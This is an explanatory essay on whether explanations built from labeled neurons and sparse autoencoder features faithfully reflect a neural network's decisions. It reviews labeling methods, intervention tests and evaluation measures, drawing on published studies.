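# Are explanations built from labeled neurons faithful to what drove a decision?

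## What a labeled unit is and what a faithful explanation must get right

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights in these layers until the outputs are good, but the people who trained the network usually cannot say how it arrives at a particular output. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often by picking out single quantities inside the network, labeling each in plain words ("snow", "California"), and explaining an output by naming the labeled quantities that were active when the network produced it. Such explanations are short and easy to read, but they can be wrong in ways that a reader cannot detect from the explanation alone.

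### Neurons, channels and directions

A unit is any single quantity inside a network that can be labeled. The most familiar unit is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result for a given input is the neuron's activation. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply each small filter at every position in the picture, producing a map of activations. A filter and its map make up a channel, which is also a unit. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) labels channels in a scene classifier that has 512 of them in its last convolutional layer.

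A layer's activations together form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in activation space, where each neuron has its own axis. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, say three parts of one to four parts of another, and a network can store a concept along such a direction. A well-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction represented gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite this in *Toy Models of Superposition* as one reason to think that networks generally represent concepts as directions.

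In some layers, there is no reason for those directions to line up with the axes. An engineer could rotate the space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and the network would compute the same outputs using different axes. This doesn't work in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so there is some pressure during training to align concepts with the axes in those layers. Some neurons in image networks line up with a recognizable concept, such as a curve. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so no single label fits them.

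The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can arise by training a very small network to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Concepts with overlapping directions interfere with each other, but only rarely if they seldom occur together. Larger spaces also have room for far more concepts, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

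Superposition is a hypothesis, distinct from the observation of polysemantic neurons. A layer that stored only a few concepts, at right angles to each other but tilted away from the neuron axes, would have polysemantic neurons without superposition. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the geometry common to polysemantic neurons with or without superposition, in which a single coordinate can cut across several meaningful directions.

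### Features from sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that no neuron matches, a researcher needs some way to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

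where $d_i$ is the direction belonging to entry $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is that entry's activation. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the size of the activations $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature; some papers call it a latent.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic then had in commercial use. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations. No feature, labeled or not, represents what a reconstruction misses, so an explanation built from features cannot include it. For this reason *Causal Abstraction*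 (2023), a general mathematical theory of such explanations, treats SAEs as approximations of the model under study.

The weights $w_i$ determine when an SAE feature is active, and the direction $d_i$ determines what it adds, but the two need not match the same concept. A feature chosen because its direction matches a known concept may never fire when that concept is present. In a toy model with known concepts, Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that this happened for 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a degraded one.

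SAEs have not entirely replaced neurons as the units of explanation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) returns to neurons, and attributes much of the preference for sparse dictionaries to a belief that neurons are uninterpretable.

### One image and one sentence

Bau and colleagues set out to test explanations such as "the classifier chose 'ski resort' for this image because its units for snow, mountains and trees were active". Explanations built from SAE features can be more specific. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and looked for the features that responded most. The top feature was one they had already labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", followed by two that fire on San Francisco places and phone numbers and one for landmarks and nature trails. They got this list only after discarding every feature that was also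 active on a picture of Taylor Swift, because some features fire strongly on nearly any image.

Their example for a sentence is the unfinished prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model completes with "Sacramento". The explanation names five features: Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles, and the Los Angeles Lakers. It reads like a chain of reasoning from the player to the state to its capital. The researchers found these features by switching off each active feature one at a time and measuring how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. Choosing the most active features instead would have given a different explanation. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal reduced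 this preference most.

When Templeton and colleagues changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the model still relied on the Kobe Bryant and Lakers features, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as one would hope. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same method found mostly features for the input words or the output word, with no interesting steps between.

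### Three claims inside every explanation

Anyone who offers an explanation of this kind is making three claims at once:

- The label is true of the unit. The snow unit fires on snow, and on little else.
- The output depends on the unit. Had the snow unit been silent, the output would have been different.
- The listed units account for most of the output. No large cause is missing from the list.

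Any of these can fail while the others hold, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. Templeton and colleagues treat the truth of the label and dependence separately, calling them "specificity" and "influence on behavior". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) also separates them. For a neuron labeled "years between 2000 and 2003", Huang and colleagues test the label by checking whether the neuron fires on those years and not on strings such as "pizza". To test dependence, they take a prompt the model completes correctly, such as "The year after Y is", change the neuron's activation, and see whether the answer changes. A neuron could pass the first test and still have no effect on the answer.

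Completeness needs another test. Bau and colleagues, for instance, removed all but 20 of the 512 channels in a layer and measured how well the network could still recognize a given scene.

A small invented case shows how easily the most active unit passes for the most important one. Let a network's score for "ski resort" be 0.1 times the activation of a "snow" unit plus 3 times the activation of a "trees" unit, and let the activations on some photograph be 4 and 1:

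$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times 4 + 3 \times 1 = 3.4$$

Removing "snow", the most active unit, lowers the score by only 0.4, while removing "trees" lowers it by 3.0, or about 88 percent. An explanation that named "snow" would seem plausible because ski resorts have snow, but it would leave out the unit with the larger effect. Both labels may be accurate. The error comes from treating a unit's activation as the size of its effect, which also depends on how the rest of the network uses that activation.

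### Plausible or faithful, encoded or used

In the invented case, "snow" is the plausible explanation and "trees" the more faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They imagine a system that explains a language model's decisions by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with any decision. So neither a reader's approval nor a user's improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false account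 of the reasons for it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and a critic can always find some input on which it fails. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. There is no settled way to measure the degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. In the abstract of a May 2026 posting of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2026) say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features capture the model's computations.

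A related distinction for single units is between encoding a concept and using it. A concept is encoded if an observer can read it off the activations, and used if the model's output depends on those activations for it. Researchers usually detect encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept (the tense of a verb, for example) from the activations. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of a multilingual language model by several methods. They then compared how accurate a probe was using the top-ranked neurons with how much changing those neurons affected the model's predictions. An intervention on tense, for example, was meant to turn "sleeps" into "slept", changing the tense but keeping the verb. The neurons most useful to the probe only partly overlapped with those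 the model used, and the ranking that gave probes the best accuracy from a handful of neurons did poorly at finding neurons the model used.

### Ways to intervene, and what each can test

A researcher can test a label by comparing it with the unit's activations on many inputs. The researcher has to change something inside the network, or at least estimate the effect of a change, to learn whether the output depends on a unit.

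Ablation replaces a unit's activation and measures the change in the output. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of inputs, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most units. Both methods test whether the output depends on the unit. When applied to all the units that an explanation leaves out, they test whether the listed units are enough to produce the output. The choice of method matters because mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the collection, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. If the photographs in the invented case all came from forests, and the trees unit averaged 1 on them, mean ablation of "trees" would leave the score at 3.4, while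 zero ablation would lower it by 3.0.

Neither kind of ablation shows that the label is right. According to *Causal Abstraction*, ablation can at best show that a model uses a concept, not how it uses it.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, gives a unit on one input the activation it has on another. For example, a beach photograph might have "snow" at 0 and "trees" at 0.2, for a score of 0.6. Copying the ski photograph's value for "trees" into the beach run raises the score to 3.0. That increase is 86 percent of the difference between the two photographs' scores, and copying "snow" supplies the other 14 percent. The swap tests dependence, and when a researcher swaps all the listed units together, the fraction of the difference recovered also measures completeness. If the two inputs differ only in the labeled concept, a successful swap supports the label by tying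 the unit to that concept. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) distinguishes two directions of copying. Copying a value into an input that lacks the behavior measures how far the unit suffices for it, and copying in the reverse direction measures how much the model relies on the unit.

Steering pushes a unit or direction up or down by an amount the researcher chooses. It shows that the unit can move the output, and how the output changes may support the label. But it is weak evidence that the output ordinarily depends on the unit, because the push can take the unit outside its natural range, the activations it has on ordinary inputs. Setting "snow" to 40 raises the score from 3.4 to 7.0, which makes "snow" look decisive even if it never exceeds 5 on real photographs and so never contributes more than 0.5 to their scores.

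Attribution estimates a unit's contribution without changing anything in the network. Templeton and colleagues multiply the unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with small changes in that activation. For the ski score this gives exactly 0.4 and 3.0, because the score is a simple sum. In a real network it is an approximation, though a fair one in their case studies, where attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8. Researchers use attribution mainly because ablating thousands of units one by one is slow. It estimates dependence, and the sum of the listed units' attributions gives a rough idea of completeness. Like ablation, it doesn't test whether the label is correct.

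Real networks seldom just add up the contributions of their units, so removing a unit can have little effect even when the unit matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit whose output needs only one of two components, so removing either one alone changes nothing and each looks unimportant. They also report cases in which a backup component makes up roughly 70 percent of the loss when another component fails. Antverg and Belinkov found a milder version of the problem with Spanish grammatical gender. Setting 50 well-chosen neurons to zero caused errors on only 1 percent of the model's predictions. Shifting those neurons toward the values typical of the other gender caused errors on 49 percent, and in 37 percent of all predictions the model produced the right word in the wrong gender.

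## How units get their labels, and how well the labels predict activation

Researchers label a unit by looking for a concept that is present in the inputs that activate it and absent from the others. Early methods used images in which people had marked concepts by hand, while later ones have a language model write the label. Both kinds produce labels easily, and much recent work is about how to tell a good label from a bad one.

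### Matching a unit to marked regions of images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each channel of an image network as if its job were to outline one concept, and measured how well it did. They merged several image collections in which people had marked textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. They then had a computer assign every pixel one of eleven color names, and tested each channel against 1,197 concepts in all. Their method has five steps:

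1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. Compare the masks with the regions marked for each concept.
5. Label the unit with the concept that matches best, provided the match exceeds a minimum.

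The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU). If $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$ on image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the region marked as concept $c$, then

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both regions, and the denominator counts the pixels that lie in at least one. Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total. Snow covers 1,600 pixels, 400 of them inside the masks, and sky covers 40,000, 500 of them inside the masks. Then

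$$\text{IoU}_{\text{snow}} = \frac{400}{1000 + 1600 - 400} \approx 0.18, \qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{sky}} = \frac{500}{1000 + 40000 - 500} \approx 0.01$$

The unit gets the label "snow", even though its mask covers more sky than snow, because the mask leaves out nearly all of the sky in the collection. Still, the mask misses 75 percent of the snow, and 60 percent of the mask is not snow.

Bau and colleagues accepted any label with an IoU above 0.04, a threshold that *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes as surprisingly low and unexplained. If a mask and a concept cover the same number of pixels, they can pass with less than 8 percent of each overlapping. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of labeled units but not the ranking of the networks. This is a fair defense of their comparison between networks, but it doesn't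 show that any particular label is reliable.

Human raters also checked the labels by looking at 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and judging whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels that people had written for the same units. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human-written ones. The method can only choose from concepts in the collection, which included few that describe what early layers respond to. Some later methods also allow logical formulas such as "water OR river".

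### Labels from the most activating images

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two other methods that don't need marked regions. MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) takes the images that activate a unit most and uses a small network trained for the task to describe them. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) starts with a list of words and uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to estimate how well each word suits each image. It then picks the word that best fits the images on which the unit is active. More recent methods give the top images to a large language model. One of them, MAIA, also lets the model generate new images and edit existing ones before it writes the label.

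These methods can produce labels that no one listed in advance. But a description based on the images that activate a unit most strongly may not fit the many inputs that activate it weakly, and the concept may also appear in inputs that don't activate the unit at all.

### Language models that write labels and predict from them

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, brought automatic labeling to text. They showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron was active, along with its activation on each token, and asked for a short label. Then they gave only the label to a second model, the simulator, which had to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

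$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the actual activation on token $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score near 0 means they are no better than guesses. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged.

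OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, received labels that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of labels scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did.

Even these scores are inflated by how the researchers chose the passages. Half were the ones that activated the neuron most, and the rest were random. Since most neurons activate little on random text, a simulator can get a good part of the score by telling the two groups apart. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this on 400 of the neurons. GPT-4's published predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the actual activations. A rule that ignored the label and predicted activity throughout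 the first five passages in each file, where the top-activating ones were stored, scored 0.227. A predictor given each passage's true average activation, but no information about individual tokens, scored 0.288.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers have since applied the same approach to SAE features, often with cheaper tests. In detection, a model reads a label and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its pipeline would cost $1,300 using an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

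Fuzzing, one of the cheaper tests, can also be passed without using the label. On Neuronpedia, a public website of labeled features, the stored fuzzing tests use 17-token passages cut so that the feature's highest activation is usually in the middle. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. This got a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages) of 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels got 0.838. The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, but a rule that only counted the marks, and depended less on the reconstruction, still reached 0.969. The language models probably weren't using the middle token this way, because they rarely agreed with Chen's rule in the few cases where it was wrong. But if a rule that doesn't use the label can beat them,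 a score of 0.838 is not much evidence that the label is good.

Scores fall on ordinary text, which is a better test. When Chen replaced the stored snippets with passages cut at random places, one commercial model's predictions got worse for 44 of 49 features. The score of a small scoring model trained on the snippets fell by 63 percent. The new passages also differed in length and content, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Still, the commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the activations, which fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels help predict when these features fire, but they leave most of the variation unpredicted.

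### Measures that can't detect a bad label

The choice of passages is one instance of a wider problem. Many common measures give a wrong label the same score as a right one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on images of two dogs and a cat, but not on images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the right label is "pet".

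| Label | Share of active images that show the concept (recall) | Share of images with the concept that activate the neuron (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that activates on pets, the label "animal" scores as well on recall as "pet" does, and "dog" scores as well on precision. Perhaps the most common check is to show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so "animal" would pass easily.

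Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of the measures. Each starts with a unit, its best label and a list of the inputs that show the labeled concept. The missing labels test removes half of these inputs at random, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test adds an equal number of random inputs, as if it were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the tests on image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90 percent of units in every test. Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall).

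| Measure | Units whose score fell with half the inputs missing | Units whose score fell with extra inputs added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half on top inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For example, a concept might appear in 100 of a million images, and a unit might fire on exactly those 100. Adding 100 wrong images to the list of those showing the concept lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.9999, which is too small a drop for these tests to count as a change, while IoU falls from 1 to about 0.5. AUC, which measures how well the concept separates active from inactive inputs, has the same weakness as accuracy. This matters especially for SAE features, which are trained to fire rarely.

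Correlation passes when the inputs are a fair sample. It fails with the sampling that Bills and colleagues used, because filling half the sample with the inputs that activate the unit most makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues, who audited GPT-4's labels, found low F1 scores for some labels that had scored very well.

The two tests are a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose meaning is already known, such as the neurons in a classifier's last layer, which each stand for one class. They scored each measure on how reliably it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation scored 0.66 when half the sample came from top-activating inputs.

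### Whether other images would give the same label

A good measure can still lead to the wrong label if there are too few test images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare labeling to machine learning in reverse, because it involves searching for a human concept that fits part of a model instead of a model that fits human labels. In both cases, the best match on a sample may be partly luck. By "faithful" they mean that the label would fit the unit equally well on new inputs, which is much narrower than being true of the computation that produced an output.

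The comparison makes a guarantee from learning theory applicable. If the list of candidate concepts is finite and the test images are a random sample of the inputs that matter, then with high probability every concept's measured score is within a margin $r$ of its true score. The chosen label's true score is then at most $2r$ below the best on the list. The margin is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of images.

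For accuracy, a standard bound on averages (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the following margin, where $n$ is the number of images, $|\mathcal{C}|$ the number of concepts and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and a 5 percent chance of failure, $r$ is about 0.02. IoU excludes images that neither show the concept nor activate the unit, so its effective sample is smaller. If only 100 images count, the same formula gives 0.23, which is too wide to separate candidates with scores of 0.05 and 0.18. So the measures that handle rare concepts best need a lot of data to do it.

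Yan and colleagues also suggest a check that works with any labeling method. It relabels the unit many times, each time on a new set of images drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. If "snow" comes out nearly every time, the label is stable. If the result varies among "snow", "cloud" and "white", a single word would give a false impression of certainty, so they report a set of candidate labels, which under certain assumptions contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. They applied this to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect labels on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The guarantee requires the right concept to be among those the labeling method can choose from and to score clearly better than the others. Resampling one collection also can't show how a unit behaves on a different kind of image.

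### Human ratings beyond the top images

Correlation over all inputs passes the sanity checks, but measuring it with human raters is expensive. Rating all 50,000 images in a collection for one unit and one label would cost about $600. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, cut the cost to $2.16. They used an image-text model to estimate which images would affect the correlation most, showed raters mainly those images, and corrected the result for the uneven sampling. They also allowed for mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 23 percent of the time.

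One study tested labels from five methods on 100 neurons each in ResNet-50 and in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. For every neuron and label, three people judged each of 180 images. The best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with activation, which means they account for about 4 percent of its variation (0.2 squared).

Some of the shortfall comes from the raters' errors, and some from using labels that are either true or false of an image to predict activations that vary in strength. But scores from an automatic judge, which the researchers used to choose the five methods, were also low:

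| Labeling method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Linear Explanations also came first with the human raters. It searches for the concept that best fits a neuron's whole range of activations. MAIA and another method that uses a large language model did no better than simpler methods. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes the labels too specific, and partly to label quality that varies from neuron to neuron.

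The ranking may not carry over to other units. Network Dissection and MILAN are designed to use activation maps, which the transformer neurons in this study don't have. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers suggest that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on scene classifiers. They also suggest that language-model methods might do better on SAE features, whose top inputs tend to be more representative.

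A low score can come from a poor label or from a unit that no short label could fit. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that the usual scores don't distinguish between these causes. The difference hardly matters to someone reading an explanation, since in either case the label gives a poor idea of when the unit is active.

### Looking for inputs that break a label

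A label can predict activation well on natural text and still be wrong, if the unit responds to something simpler that usually occurs with the concept the label names. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected this of the SAE features that several earlier papers had linked to reasoning. Researchers had picked the features that were much more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, but step-by-step solutions are also full of words like "wait" and "let".

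An SAE's training may favor features for fixed cues, such as the word "wait". Ma and colleagues consider an activation vector that combines a cue with a second part, which varies with how the reasoning is phrased and is spread over many directions. If the dictionary entries are at right angles to each other, the penalty on activations reduces each coordinate by a fixed amount, and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that amount. If the cue has size 1 and the varying part has a typical total size of 1 spread over 100 directions, each coordinate of the varying part is typically about 0.1. A reduction of 0.3 then leaves the cue at 0.7 and sets nearly all the other coordinates to zero. This idealized model doesn't describe how SAEs actually train, but it gives a reason to expect features for the cue.

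Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, across six open models. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text and found the tokens that activated each feature most. They then inserted a few of these tokens, sometimes with the words that usually came before them, into web text with no reasoning in it. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became more active, counting weak effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. In the main experiments, between 23 and 66 percent showed a large effect.

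A harder test used 248 of the features that passed. For each feature, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting instead of reasoning. The model then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the feature's top passages to keep the reasoning but change the wording. Text without reasoning counted against the label if it activated the feature at more than half its highest activation on the original passages. A paraphrase counted against the label if the feature stayed below 5 percent of that highest activation. None of the 248 passed as a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of "We are given".

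The test was strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also made the final classification. Many labels that seem sound might fail such a test. The result also does not show that the models have no internal representation of reasoning, which could be spread over many features or mixed with cues in a single feature, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. But the features activated on text without reasoning and barely activated on reasoning that was worded differently, which is hard to reconcile with the label. An explanation that listed one of them as "reasoning" would misreport what the model had detected, even though the feature separated the two original datasets well.

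### What a good fit leaves open

All these scores compare a unit's activations on some inputs with the presence of a concept in the same inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly every published measure can be written in this form. A high score on a sound measure is evidence that the label fits the unit, at least for inputs like those in the test. But the calculation doesn't include the network's output, so the score would be the same even if the unit had no effect on later layers.

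Bau and colleagues rotated the activation space of a layer with 256 channels, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones, and then labeled the new units. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. This is good evidence that the original channels were special, since otherwise the random mixtures would have matched about as many concepts. But the next layer can undo the rotation, so most of the labels can disappear without any change in the network's outputs.

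Even a label that perfectly describes when a unit activates doesn't explain what the unit does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. "Periods" would be the right label in both cases, but the neuron would affect different outputs.

A unit with the wrong label can also affect the output. Ma and colleagues amplified one of their supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, and the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. They increased the feature's activation by twice its highest value on reasoning text, which put it well outside its natural range.

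## Units with more than one meaning

An explanation of one decision needs labels that are right for that decision's input. A polysemantic unit's label can fit the unit's strongest activations well and still be wrong about the photograph or sentence being processed.

### Formulas built from AND, OR and NOT

One remedy is to allow more complicated labels. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) first used Network Dissection to give a single-concept label to each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a small network trained to recognize scenes. They then searched for logical formulas that matched each channel better. They started with the channel's ten best single concepts, joined each to other concepts with AND, OR or AND NOT, and kept the ten new formulas with the highest IoU. They repeated this until the formulas contained up to ten concepts.

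Network Dissection labeled channel 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raised this to 0.12, and one with ten raised it to 0.17. The longest formula combines bullrings with pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings. The channel evidently responds to sports fields in general. An explanation that listed "bullring" for a photograph of a tennis court would name something that isn't in the picture.

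Across all the channels, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten. An IoU of 0.099 is still low. If a mask and a formula covered equal areas, only 18 percent of each would overlap. Some of the rise may also come from chance matches to the particular images, which are more likely with longer formulas. This kind of search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) reports that it did so in 33 percent of cases in one test on DenseNet, another image network.

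Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels by hand. They judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which seems to pick out vertical rails, a pattern that nobody had labeled in the image collection. The other 31 percent were polysemantic, including one that matched both bookcases and fire stations. For a channel like this, the formula lists possibilities, and anyone explaining a decision has to look at the image to see which applies.

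The formulas can also help predict how an edit to the input will change the output. Because these channels feed directly into the final scores, Mu and Andreas could see which ones raised the score for a given class. They chose channels whose formulas included a concept that didn't belong with the class, then edited images to add or remove that concept. One channel that raised the score for "clean room" also responded to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Another raised the score for "swimming hole" and responded to water that wasn't blue, and making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

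They did the same with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model switched its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", although the right answer was now "neutral".

These worked examples show that a formula can predict a changed output, but not how often it does. Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted objects and found the igloo "quite reliable" as long as it wasn't too small. Pasting a cradle into a street to produce "fire escape" worked less reliably. Editing an image also changes many channels at once, so a successful edit doesn't show that the channel that suggested it caused the new prediction. The blue-water edit changed the predictions of other networks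 too, and those don't contain that channel. Mu and Andreas attribute this to biases in the shared training data and warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

### How much the strongest activations matter

Network Dissection and these formulas describe only the top 0.5 percent of a channel's activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They worked with ResNet-50 and ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into classes. They set each channel to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on every test image. (The loss grows as the network gives the right class a lower probability.) The impact of channel $k$ on image $x$ is

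$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

where $\Delta\text{Acc}_k$ is the accuracy with the channel minus the accuracy without it, and $\Delta L_k$ is the same difference for the loss. Each is a fraction of the network's total over all images. With the $N$ images in order of activation, strongest first, the Top Impact of the leading fraction $\beta$ is

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}$$

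If a channel mattered equally on every image, its Top Impact would equal $\beta$. The averages over all channels were:

| Most activating images counted | Share of all images | Share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
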